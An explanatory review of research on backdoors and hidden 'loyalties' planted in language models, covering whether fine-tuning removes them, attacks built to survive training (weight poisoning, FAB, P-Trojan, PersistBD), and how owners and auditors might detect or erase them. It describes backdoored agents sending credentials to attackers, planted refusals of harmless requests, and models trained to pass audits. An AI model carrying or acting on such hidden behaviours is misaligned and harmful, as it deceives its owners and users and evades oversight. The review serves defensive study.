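Backdoors sometimes returned during the same training that had suppressed them. In several runs on helpful answers, the hateful replies became rare or vanished early, then reappeared as training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped at about the same time. The problem was not confined to high learning rates, and it was much rarer with pirate training. The team could not explain or predict it. An owner who stopped training and tested the model while the hateful replies were absent would get a clean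 result, but might get a different one after the next routine update.

### Fifteen backdoors and the cost of removing them

The same researchers then widened the test to fifteen backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. Some made the model insult or compliment the user, and others made it refuse, switch to Spanish or keep mentioning cats. The researchers wanted to know how much ability the model would have to lose for someone to remove each backdoor.

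Let c be the share of its original mathematics score that a model keeps after the removal attempt, and b the share of the bad behaviour that remains. There is a trivial way to reduce b. The owner could answer a fraction q of requests with the original model and the rest with a broken model that can do nothing at all. On average this gives

c = q and b = q

so giving up 10 percent of the mathematics score removes 10 percent of the bad behaviour without any skill. A removal method is useful only to the extent that it does better than this.

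Against the sturdier backdoors, pirate training removed only about 25 percent of the bad behaviour, on average, before the mathematics score fell by 10 percent. That is better than the trivial method, but it left most of the bad behaviour in place.

Most of the common ways of building a test model gave far more fragile results. Some researchers put a hidden instruction in the prompt, and pirate training overcame this with no loss of mathematical ability, probably because the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. Backdoors the team trained with LoRA, the small add-on, were also much less durable than those trained into all the weights. Durability also depended on the behaviour, as some backdoors survived even when planted with LoRA and others were fragile even when planted in all the weights.

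The team found no clear pattern in which behaviours last, though they saw a weak sign that hostile ones outlast friendly ones. They did not compare refusals with other behaviours as a group, so the results for these backdoors don't show whether a loyalty that works by helping outlasts one that works by refusing.

Several explanations from the earlier work also did not hold up. Longer backdoor training stopped improving durability beyond a certain point, and the optimiser that had seemed to strengthen one large sleeper agent made little difference. Distillation again made backdoors less durable. Model size had little or no effect in a test of two backdoors on models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights.

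When the team included training examples in which a password switched the bad behaviour off, the behaviour became easier to remove. The researchers' best guess is that these examples kept the normal behaviour easy to bring back. Training a narrow loyalty also requires many examples of when not to act on it, since the model would otherwise reveal it in the wrong situations. If the same effect applies, the examples that keep the loyalty secret could also make it easier to train away, though nobody has tested this.

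A recently planted behaviour might fade simply because later training erases what a model learned most recently. To check this, the team taught a model the answers to a general knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very few of the answers, so recency alone doesn't explain why backdoors fade, though memorised answers may be easier to retain than a complicated behaviour.

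Fragile test models can also mislead people who study detection. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that an auditor who fine-tunes a model to make it reveal a deception may accidentally erase the deception. The model then appears honest, and the auditing method seems to have worked.

### How the remover trains the model

Training on helpful answers and training on pirate speech are both supervised fine-tuning. A provisional comparison of five training algorithms suggests that the choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the choice of data. The comparison used three hidden objectives, planted in models with 3 to 20 billion weights. For two of them, the model learned to copy an answer that the prompt gave away, either in grading code or in data attached to the question. For the third, it learned to agree with an authority quoted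 in the prompt, whether or not the authority was right.

Unlike the pirate training, this was targeted removal. The cleaning data contained the same cues as the planting data, but with the correct answers.

| Algorithm | Average reduction in the planted behaviour | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83% | 63–95% |
| SDFT, which learns from a teacher's signal | 16% | 0–70% |
| GRPO and PPO, two forms of reinforcement learning | 13% | 0–98% |
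| DPO | 1% in eight of nine conditions | 68% in the ninth |

Reinforcement learning failed because it had nothing to compare. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and gives answer i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the spread of the rewards. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If every answer in the group follows the planted objective, they all earn the same reward, the top of the fraction is zero, and the model learns nothing. Suppose the model gives the planted answer 99.9 percent of the time. Then fewer than one group of eight in a hundred will contain any other answer. In the runs that failed, the training logs showed no useful comparison at any step. Chance also played a part: on Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO removed 77 to 87 percent of the two answer-copying behaviours with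 some random seeds and none with another.

The same weakness may help to explain the results in *Sleeper Agents*. Reinforcement learning in that paper did not include the trigger, so the model rarely or never produced the bad behaviour and there was little or nothing to punish. The bad behaviour always appeared here, which left no better answer to reward.

DPO failed for a different reason. Its loss for a pair of answers is

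−log σ(m), where m = β[log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))]

Here p₀ is an answer's probability before the cleaning, p is its probability now, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends on how far the probabilities have moved, not on which answer is now more likely. In an invented example with β = 1, the planted model gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion. If DPO raises this to one in a million, m is about 6.9 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.001. The training looks finished, but the model will still give the planted answer almost every time.

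The loss in supervised fine-tuning is −log p(good), which in this example falls only from 20.7 to 13.8. Training therefore keeps pushing the model strongly toward the right answer until that answer is likely.

SebastianP, one of the researchers who studied the fifteen backdoors, had guessed that reinforcement learning would be much worse at removing them. He also found that DPO could not properly teach a model to talk like a pirate, which fits its failure here.

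The largest model already followed the cues between 88 and 98 percent of the time before any planting, so its tests mostly measured the removal of behaviour it already had. The researchers acknowledge that their set-up favours supervised fine-tuning, because the person cleaning the model knew exactly what to overwrite. An owner with only general safety data might see a different ranking.

### Backdoors in agents

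An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands or sending money, so a surviving backdoor can do direct harm. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's code-writing models. The backdoor made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker when a marker appeared in the material it was reading. To imitate a developer who adapts someone else's model for programming work, they then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 successful attempts at ordinary programming tasks, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded working solutions. The table gives the percentage of triggered tests in which the attack succeeded.

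| Model size | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion weights | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion weights | 100 | 7 | 8 |

The fine-tuning results count against the prediction that a narrow behaviour will survive ordinary training because the training data seldom include its trigger. The developer's data had nothing to do with the backdoor, yet fine-tuning removed at least 80 percent of it. However, the data came from the same kind of task the attacker had used to plant the backdoor, and data from a different kind of task might have removed less. Continuing the same fine-tuning on the 7-billion-weight model reduced the remainder but did not eliminate it.

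A planted behaviour can still be dangerous if later training leaves it with a low success rate, because the agent may encounter the trigger many times. If the attack succeeds 7 percent of the time, ten independent encounters give the attacker about a 52 percent chance of at least one success.

Reinforcement learning left what remained of the planted behaviour roughly unchanged. In a separate test that placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the success rate of the largest model's backdoor rose from 6 to 12 percent. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the difference is about one and a half standard errors and may well be chance. *Sleeper Agents* also reported a slight rise in one configuration and, as Zhan and colleagues point out, left open whether it was noise.

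The largest model solved 33.7 percent of a standard set of programming tasks before the backdoor was planted, but only 6.7 percent afterwards. Few buyers would overlook such a loss, so this model's results may not apply to a more carefully planted backdoor.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied a model owner who, unlike the developer in Zhan and colleagues' study, suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The owner plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping this will also remove the unknown one. All the experiments used Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, with triggers such as the user's location or language and actions such as deleting files or transferring money.

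Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor had very uneven effects on the original. The second backdoor itself took hold in 100 of them.

| What happened to the original backdoor | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Erased: the original action almost never followed the trigger, and the model seldom recognised the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised the trigger but almost never took the original action | 19 |
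| Partial survival: the original action still followed some of the time | 10 |
| Persistence: the original action still followed at least half the time | 15 |

The researchers could distinguish recognising a trigger from acting on it because they had trained each model to announce when it noticed one. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. This happened more often when both triggers were the same type, such as two languages, and in such pairs the original backdoor never persisted. The owner can't use this without knowing what type of trigger to look for.

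The second step, training away the known backdoor, worked better. The original attack's success rate fell below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs when the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the trigger and decline the action. But the first step had already removed many of the original backdoors in these runs, so the results overstate how well the second step removes backdoors that survive the first.

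An attacker can also plant several backdoors together. In models with two to four of them, planting another erased only 36 percent of the originals. Training away the new backdoor then left the surviving originals with success rates below 5 percent in 19 of 21 results. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues trained away one of the originals directly without adding a backdoor, as an owner who had found its trigger could do. Its companions' success rates also fell below 5 percent in 52 of 60 results. An owner who identifies one backdoor may therefore be able to remove others without finding them, although one companion in the tests kept working every time.

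Durability also depended on which model had written the examples used to plant the backdoor. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived and planted them again with examples from a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but later training erased four of the five. An attacker who tested the backdoors before that training could not have seen the difference. The researchers treat the pattern as a tendency because there were so few cases.

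These are all fairly simple backdoors. A narrow loyalty has to recognise a situation however someone describes it, so it may be spread more widely through the model or tied more closely to the model's ordinary knowledge. Either could make the loyalty last longer or disappear sooner, and we can't tell which from the backdoor experiments.

### Suppression and removal

A behaviour is suppressed when the model no longer shows it but still contains what it needs to produce it. It has been removed only if that is gone too. Both look the same in an ordinary test, even one that includes the trigger. Such a test can also miss a low rate. If the behaviour fails to appear in 100 trials, its true rate could still be about 3 percent, since

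(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

and a result with a one-in-twenty chance is not rare enough to rule out.

Further training is a better test, as Qi and colleagues showed for unlearning. To check whether a backdoor remains, the tester trains the cleaned model on harmless material and tries the trigger again.

| Test | Result if the behaviour is gone | Result if it is only suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the new style or task with harmless data, then try the trigger | The behaviour stays away | The behaviour returns |
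| Continue ordinary training and test at many points | The rate stays at the level of a model that never had the backdoor | The rate may rise again |
| Plant the behaviour again with a few examples | The model learns it as slowly as an untouched model | The model learns it faster |
| Examine the model's internal activity when the trigger is present | No sign that the trigger is special | Signs of the trigger remain |

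Pirate training failed the test in the first row, but supervised fine-tuning did better in the five-algorithm comparison. After cleaning, the models followed the planted cues in 26 to 34 percent of cases, compared with 33 to 44 percent for models that had never had the hidden objectives. More supervised fine-tuning on harmless questions reduced the rate further. Further training with DPO raised it by about 4 percentage points on average, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

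The results may differ because the fine-tuning data in that comparison contained the cues, so the model learned a new response to them that overwrote the old one. The pirate data never included the trigger, so training could change how the model spoke in general without changing what it had learned about the trigger. This would make targeted removal more permanent as well as more effective, but the studies used different models and behaviours, so it is only a plausible reading.

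One result in the five-algorithm comparison shows why an untouched model is needed as a control. DPO had reduced one planted behaviour in the largest model to 31 percent, and later training with DPO brought it back to 90.5 percent. The same model had followed the cue 88.5 percent of the time before the behaviour was planted, so the later training may have restored its original behaviour rather than a planted one that had only been suppressed.

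A model's internal activity could in principle reveal a suppressed behaviour without waiting for it to return. Huang and colleagues used a technique that estimates which words this activity favours at each stage of computation. In the cleaned model they examined, the old trigger no longer led to the harmful action, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the ten most favoured at intermediate stages. Recognition of the trigger had apparently outlasted the behaviour. Later training may be able to build on that recognition, though its presence doesn't prove that the harmful action could return.

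Evidence from a model's internals depends on how the behaviour was planted. Hubinger's colleagues found that a simple measure of internal activity could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, but he cautions that the artificial way they had planted the behaviour might make this result unrepresentative. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested this concern on 54 small models trained in seven ways. The training strongly and unpredictably affected how easily internal methods could read a planted behaviour, even between models that showed the behaviour equally often. The behaviour was fairly often harder to read when researchers mixed the planted examples into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. A supplier with access to the whole training process could plant a loyalty in that way, and an owner who then found no internal trace of it could not conclude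 that fine-tuning had removed it.

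## Has persistence been deliberately engineered into planted behaviours?

Yes, researchers have done this for simple behaviours. Since 2020, they have trained backdoors to survive later fine-tuning, and the most durable last much longer than ordinary ones. However, most tests involve users who don't suspect a backdoor, and no published experiment appears to have made a hidden loyalty tamper-resistant and then tried to remove it.

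### Poisoned weights that anticipate fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, considered an attacker who publishes a language model with a backdoor, knowing that anyone who downloads it will fine-tune it before use. The attacker looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of: L_b(FT(θ))

where FT(θ) stands for the weights after the user's fine-tuning, and L_b is a loss that is low when the backdoor works. The fine-tuned model must also do its ordinary job about as well as a clean one, or the user would notice. TAR's objective has the same form, with a simulated attack in place of the user's fine-tuning and a safeguard in place of the backdoor.

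Kurita and colleagues estimated the effect of a single fine-tuning step instead of simulating a whole course of fine-tuning, using the same first-order approximation as for SEAM. Let g_b be the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_c the gradient of the user's loss. If g_b · g_c is negative, a small step of the user's training weakens the backdoor. The method therefore penalises opposing gradients, whereas SEAM encourages them.

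In a footnote, Kurita and colleagues describe their method as an approximation of meta-learning, the field that Henderson and colleagues drew on two years later to protect models against misuse. Attackers and defenders seem to have separately developed similar methods from meta-learning.

The experiments used BERT, an early language model, to classify sentiment and detect offensive posts and spam. After fine-tuning, the strongest version of the attack made the model misclassify all the triggered negative reviews and at least 96 percent of the triggered offensive posts, even when the attacker had only similar data from another source. The attack was less effective on spam, succeeding about 58 percent of the time when the attacker had full access to the user's data.

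One of the experiments came fairly close to a planted loyalty. Kurita and colleagues tied the names of five technology companies to positive sentiment. After fine-tuning, the model classed every negative sentence containing one of the names as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary sentences was still 92 percent. The researchers pointed out that a company could use the method to favour itself. However, the model had only a fixed association between a name and a label, and no goal.

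The backdoors' success depended on how the user trained the model. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, their success rate on sentiment tasks fell to between 50 and 63 percent. Kurita and colleagues suggested that users could defend themselves by training at close to the highest learning rate the model can tolerate, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat.

A later paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), reported that fine-tuning erases backdoors in the upper layers, and planted them in the first layers instead. Results from that period may not carry over to current models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of attacks under the same conditions and found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern open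 models.

### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) used simulated fine-tuning to plant a behaviour that appears only after a user fine-tunes the released model on their own harmless data. Their method, FAB, fine-tunes a copy of the model, measures whether the behaviour has appeared in the copy, and adjusts the original accordingly. It uses TAR's shortcut of treating the effect of fine-tuning as a fixed shift in the weights.

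| | TAR | Kurita and colleagues | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim after someone else's fine-tuning | The safeguard still works | The backdoor still works | The hidden behaviour appears |
| Aim before it | The safeguard works and the model keeps its abilities | The model looks like a good one to fine-tune | The model behaves normally |
| How the method anticipates fine-tuning | Simulated attacks | A comparison of gradients | Simulated fine-tuning, plus random changes to the weights |

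FAB is the published attack most similar to TAR. Gloaguen and colleagues cite TAR as a defensive use of meta-learning, so FAB was not an independent discovery. But FAB uses fine-tuning to bring out a behaviour, so it doesn't test whether hardening can protect a behaviour from removal.

The FAB experiments used three models with up to 3 billion weights. The planted behaviours included mentioning a fast-food brand in unrelated answers and refusing harmless requests. Before fine-tuning, the models named the brand in 0.3 percent of answers. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared after fine-tuning, in percent.

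| User's training data | Brand, Llama-3.2-1B | Brand, Phi-2 | Refusal, Llama-3.2-1B | Refusal, Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Programming | 11.3 | 47.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 65.3 | 25.2 | 21.7 |
| Biomedical questions | 48.3 | 43.8 | not reported | not reported |

After the same training, models without the planted behaviours almost never named the brand and refused between 0.4 and 6.3 percent of the harmless requests. Refusal was therefore harder to bring out than advertising, except on mathematics with the smaller model, where the two were close. Gloaguen and colleagues had expected this because most fine-tuning data teach a model to answer. The result fits the prediction that a loyalty which works by helping will outlast one which works by refusing, although the two behaviours also differed in other ways.

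The third planted behaviour was a loss of safeguards. Before fine-tuning, a version of Llama-3.2-3B prepared with FAB gave harmful answers about as rarely as the original model. After fine-tuning, it complied with 56 to 95 percent of harmful requests, depending on the user's data, compared with 11 to 43 percent for the original after the same training. Since harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals anyway, an owner might well blame their own training for the change.

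One weakness in the argument that hardening could protect a loyalty is that an attacker has to guess what data the owner will train on. Guessing correctly mattered less than one might expect for FAB, which simulated fine-tuning on general-purpose data. The attack was less effective when it simulated fine-tuning on the user's own dataset instead.

Other differences in how the user fine-tuned the model mattered a great deal. In five repeated runs on the smallest model, the brand appeared in an average of 44 percent of answers after ordinary fine-tuning on biomedical questions, but in only 9 percent when the user trained with LoRA. Changing the learning rate in either direction brought it below 5 percent. Gloaguen and colleagues describe FAB as robust, and the brand did still appear in 31 percent of answers after 10,000 steps of training. But the drops with LoRA and other learning rates look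 like the brittleness that Qi and colleagues found in TAR. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that brittleness matters less to an attacker, who gains something whenever a reasonable number of users happen to activate the behaviour.

The models also lost some ability. The Llama-3.2-3B model scored 56 percent on school mathematics instead of 69, a much smaller loss than TAR caused but one a careful buyer could notice. Users can protect themselves by repeating their safety tests after fine-tuning, since the behaviour emerges within a few hundred steps. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to the weights, or storing them at lower precision, to bring out a dormant behaviour with less computation.

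### P-Trojan: a backdoor that ordinary training reinforces

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, returned to the comparison of gradients. Their method, P-Trojan, chooses the backdoor so that its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of an ordinary task. Training on the task then tends to strengthen the backdoor too. They measure the agreement by the cosine

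cos = (g_b · g_c) / (‖g_b‖‖g_c‖)

which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In one comparison, an ordinary backdoor had a cosine of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent after fine-tuning on clean examples. P-Trojan's had a cosine of 0.60 and stayed at 100 percent.

Cui and colleagues presented P-Trojan at the AAAI conference in January 2026, testing it on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The backdoor made models meant to judge film reviews reply that they could not answer. To imitate a cautious user, the team fine-tuned each model on clean reviews, then on mathematics and programming. P-Trojan kept 99 to 100 percent of its original success rate in all three models. An ordinary backdoor fell to zero in one model and to 2 percent in another.

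These figures depend on what the user trains on. During the mathematics and programming stage, the user also kept training the model on clean reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. Without that review training, the success rate on the largest model fell to 67 percent, and accuracy on reviews fell to 81 percent. The backdoor seems to last best when the user maintains the skill it is attached to, which an owner who bought the model for that skill has reason to do.

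The persistence score can also be misleading, because it divides the final success rate by the initial one. A competing method that directly edits the weights worked only 53 percent of the time at first and 52 percent at the end, so it scored 98 percent for persistence. P-Trojan started at 100 percent, so its scores don't have this problem.

Cui and colleagues support the method with a bound. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by at most Δ and doesn't make the model worse at the ordinary task. Then, under their assumptions,

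L_b after ≤ L_b before + (β/2)Δ² − vΔG·cos

where β, G and v are positive constants that depend on the model and the training. The last part is the benefit of alignment, and it grows in proportion to Δ. The part with Δ² grows faster. The bound therefore rules out any weakening only while

Δ ≤ 2vG·cos / β

The guarantee does not hold beyond that point, even if the gradients agree perfectly. Like the defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed, it covers only limited changes, so it no longer applies if an owner changes the model enough.

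P-Trojan's planted behaviour was a refusal, and it persisted almost perfectly. This complicates the evidence from FAB. Refusals may be harder to preserve by default, but a planter who prepares for later training can apparently make a simple one last. A published detector that examines internal activity still caught 99 percent of inputs containing the backdoor's trigger in the largest model, though it also wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean inputs.

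### PersistBD: backdoors in software agents

An agent's developer usually trains it more heavily than the users in these earlier experiments did. Zhan and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor mostly faded during such training, and in the same October 2026 paper they tried to make a backdoor that would survive it.

Their analysis starts from the first-order approximation that Kurita and colleagues used. The backdoor's loss after a training step depends on its loss beforehand, which they call strength, and on how well the backdoor and fine-tuning gradients agree, which they call compatibility. To study strength, they built variants of a backdoored model with roughly equal compatibility. After fine-tuning, the backdoor worked 23 percent of the time in the weakest variants and up to 95 percent in the strongest. Greater compatibility also generally helped the backdoor persist, though less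 consistently.

A success rate can't rise above 100 percent, so differences in a backdoor's strength are easy to overlook. A backdoor may work every time whether the model gives the planted action a probability of 99 percent or 99.9999 percent, but later training would have to weaken the second much more to remove it. This may be one reason why some of Huang and colleagues' backdoors worked equally well at first but fared so differently in later training.

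PersistBD takes a model that already has a backdoor and trains it further to raise both strength and compatibility. The attacker knows what kind of work the developer wants the agent to do but never sees the developer's data. The table gives the percentage of triggered tests in which the agent sent the credentials to the attacker.

| Model size | After fine-tuning, ordinary backdoor | After fine-tuning, PersistBD | After reinforcement learning, ordinary backdoor | After reinforcement learning, PersistBD |
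|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8 | 21 | 7 | 22 |
| 7 billion weights | 20 | 74 | 20 | 76 |
| 30 billion weights | 7 | 37 | 8 | 36 |

The improvement is large on the 7-billion-weight model and smaller on the others. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so even the 13-point gain on the smallest model is unlikely to be due to chance in testing. However, the paper appears to report only one training run per entry, and repeated runs considerably changed the results for TAR. When the trigger came as early as possible in the task, PersistBD reached 42 percent on the middle model after reinforcement learning but only 1 percent on the smallest.

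After the developer's training, the hardened models solved at least as many programming tasks as the models with an ordinary backdoor. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because planting the backdoor had already badly damaged the largest model.

When Zhan and colleagues removed the part of the method that encourages compatibility, the backdoor also activated in 99 percent of clean tests, and the developer's fine-tuning soon erased it completely. The quick erasure may have happened because a behaviour that appears everywhere conflicts with ordinary training data. However, compatibility was also poor in that model, and the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

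They also compared PersistBD with P-Trojan in an earlier experiment, where the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor worked 40 percent of the time, P-Trojan's 52 percent and PersistBD's 80 percent. A combination of the two methods reached 100 percent, but they have not repeated that test with separate data. P-Trojan's persistence of over 99 percent did not carry over when another team implemented it on a larger model and a different task. Hardened safeguards have often done worse when other teams tested them too, and no other team has yet tested PersistBD.

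### What nobody has tested

In most of these experiments, the user wants a model that is good at some task and doesn't know it contains a backdoor. Cui and colleagues came closest to simulating an owner who suspects one, by fine-tuning on clean examples of the task they had used to plant the backdoor. They call this the worst case for the attacker, but it is still untargeted removal because the clean examples never contain the trigger.

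An owner who knew the trigger could train the model to give the right answer when the trigger is present. Compatibility with ordinary training would be little protection then. If p(planted) and p(right) are the probabilities of the two answers to the same triggered input, then

p(planted) ≤ 1 − p(right)

so once training raises the right answer to 99 percent, the planted one can't be above 1 percent. An attacker could hope only to slow that training down, as TAR tries to slow down a misuser. Targeted supervised fine-tuning worked well on unhardened behaviours in the comparison of five training algorithms, but none of the hardened backdoors described here has gone through a comparable test.

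Even some untargeted methods haven't been tried on hardened backdoors. Zhan and colleagues found that more training on the developer's original data left the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model at 16 percent, whereas training on data the model hadn't seen reduced it from 17 to 2 percent. The new data came from failed attempts at programming tasks, and that training ran for longer, so the data's novelty may not fully explain the difference. They don't report the same treatment for the models hardened with PersistBD. Nobody appears to have tried pirate-style training on hardened backdoors either.

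The planted behaviours were also much simpler than a general loyalty, and simpler than even Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty. Each had a fixed target, such as a label, a brand name, a stock refusal or a particular command, so the attacker could measure success exactly. These experiments don't show whether a generally loyal model's judgement about its principal's interests would survive too.

No published study appears to have applied tamper-resistant training to a hidden loyalty or objective and then tried to remove it. A convincing test would compare the same loyalty with and without hardening, under both untargeted and targeted removal. It would also need repeated runs, a check for lost abilities and, given the history of TAR, a second team to attempt the removal. Until someone runs such a test, the case that hardening would protect a loyalty rests on the similarity of the objectives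 and on results from simple backdoors.

### Publishing research on planted loyalties

Running that test would mean building a model with a planted loyalty that is hard to remove, and researchers disagree about how much of such work to publish. There appears to be no confirmed real example to study, so supporters of publishing argue that detection and removal methods will stay untested unless researchers make model organisms and share them. They want the defences to be mature before anyone seriously tries to plant a loyalty. Others worry that a paper explaining how to build a durable loyalty would teach attackers to do it.

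One proposal is to share models with hidden loyalties as test material, under agreed standards for responsible disclosure. A more cautious version is to publish the model and the findings but not how the model was made, because auditors can practise finding and removing a loyalty without knowing how it was planted.

Zhan and colleagues say they will avoid releasing trained backdoored models, but they published their code and described their training in detail. Gloaguen and colleagues released their code under a licence that permits only research use. They argue that awareness is key to defence and that their demonstrations do little harm in their current form. A licence may restrain a company, but it would do little to stop someone already planning to sabotage a model.

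Withholding the models protects people who might download one by mistake, but other teams must then rebuild the backdoors before they can test a defence. Withholding the method makes results harder to interpret. The rebuilt sleeper agents and *The Model Organism Lottery* showed that results can depend on how researchers plant a behaviour, so a team that received only a finished model could not tell whether its results came from the loyalty or from the method used to plant it. Sharing the method privately with vetted teams would reduce this problem, but someone would have to decide which teams to trust.

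Secrecy would also hide only part of what an attacker needs. Developers of safeguards publish their hardening methods so that others can use and criticise them, and FAB shows how easily the same techniques can be repurposed. Researchers can still keep something useful from attackers by not publishing how to plant a loyalty, because nobody has publicly shown how to build a general one.

Authors who publish an attack could include more of the information defenders need. Zhan and colleagues call for stronger ways to detect and remove inherited backdoors, and they already had a fresh dataset that nearly eliminated the ordinary backdoor. If they had reported how the hardened version responded to the same data, owners would know whether that inexpensive defence still works.

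## Who could still remove a hardened behaviour?

People who know what the behaviour is, or who have a copy of the model from before someone added it, can probably still remove it. Safeguards are fragile largely because the people attacking them know what they want to change. A planted loyalty may be just as fragile once someone identifies it. Until then, the model's owner has to train the model without knowing what to change, and we can learn little from tests on safeguards about how well that would work.

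### Removers who know the target

Someone who wants to misuse a model always knows which behaviour to target. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how little training such a person may need. They used eight methods, including TAR, to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They then fine-tuned the best model from each method for 1 to 50 steps on at most 400 examples.

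For seven of the eight methods, the most effective attack raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions by more than 30 percentage points. Even a single training step on 64 extracts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the methods. The exception was TAR, where the best attack raised accuracy only from 28 to 36 percent. But TAR had cut the model's score on a conversation test from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, so Che and colleagues considered its resistance unremarkable.

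An owner who has discovered a loyalty is in a similar position to the misuser, because she can train the model on examples of impartial answers. If hardening protects loyalties no better than it protects safeguards, she might need a few hundred extra training steps to remove the loyalty.

However, the owner has to be more thorough than a misuser. A misuser has succeeded if he gets useful answers to 95 percent of his harmful requests, but an owner who removes a loyalty from 95 percent of the situations in which it appears still has a problem. If those situations come up in 200 conversations a day, the model will still serve the principal in ten of them. She also has to think of the remaining situations before she can test for them.

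She can make up for this by abandoning the model, which a misuser who wants a working one can't do. Discovering one loyalty may also expose others. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that defenders only have to catch a loyalty once per principal. If investigators find that one model favours a particular executive, they know what to look for in the company's other models.

### Removers with a list of suspects

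An owner who hasn't discovered a loyalty may still be able to guess whom it would serve. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a forum post, points out that the plausible principals are a short list of company employees, government officials and others in the supply chain. Joe Kwon argues much the same in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. By contrast, a goal that emerged by accident in training could be almost anything.

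The owner could test each name on the list. For instance, she could make the same harmful request in each candidate's name and see whether the model complies more readily for one of them. Or she could look for signs in the model's internal activity that it treats one candidate as an authority. According to the post, a competent attacker would have trained the model to pass the obvious versions of these tests, so the prompts would have to be realistic.

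A model with a general loyalty may also need to receive new instructions as its principal's interests change, and to recognise whom they come from. The post suggests that defenders could exploit this by impersonating the principal and watching what the model does. This wouldn't work on a narrow loyalty that never takes instructions from anyone.

The owner could also skip the testing and train the model to be impartial about everyone on the list. With 500 candidates and 200 examples for each, she would need 100,000 examples, which a language model could write. The attack with harmless biology papers gives some reason to think this could work, because it succeeded without any examples of the hazardous material. But that attack recovered knowledge the model still had, whereas the owner wants to remove a disposition.

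She also couldn't tell whether the training had worked. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, training on inputs that resembled the trigger taught models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. If she trained against a loyalty using the right principal but the wrong situations, the model might likewise learn to recognise more precisely when to act on it.

### Removers who know nothing

An owner with no suspicions, or only vague ones, trains on whatever her own work requires. Suppose she fine-tunes for 5,000 steps with 16 examples in each step, and one example in 10,000 involves the condition that activates the loyalty. About eight of her 80,000 examples are then relevant. Someone misusing a model who trains it on a hundred harmful examples uses more than ten times as many relevant examples, in far fewer steps.

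This is why results from targeted attacks are a poor guide to untargeted removal. When researchers report that a safeguard withstood 300 steps, nearly all of those steps trained directly against the safeguard. An owner's 5,000 untargeted steps might have little effect on the loyalty.

Counting relevant examples is only a rough guide, since general training can also change behaviour that its data doesn't cover. Pirate-style training removed some backdoors even though the training data never included the trigger. Tests on safeguards can't show how often this happens with loyalties, hardened or not.

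Tom Davidson's 2026 research directions for Forethought include several experiments on this kind of owner. In one, the defender plants ten new passwords that trigger bad behaviour, then trains them all away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Huang and colleagues have since tried something similar with a single extra backdoor, and their results were mixed but fairly encouraging.

Davidson also suggests overriding the loyalty without removing it. The defender plants several passwords that trigger bad behaviour, along with a master password that cancels them. The defender then puts the master password into every prompt the model receives in use, hoping that it will also cancel the attacker's password. This might work even on a loyalty that resists erasure. But the attacker's password might work differently from the defender's passwords, in which case the master password would have no effect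 on it.

### Fine-tuning as an audit

Auditors also fine-tune models to find out what they can do. They train a copy for a few steps towards a suspected ability and measure whether it appears. If it does, the model probably had the ability already. Che and colleagues compare this to testing a building under several times the load it will bear. A model that stays harmless after someone tampers with its weights will probably also stay harmless when someone only types a clever prompt.

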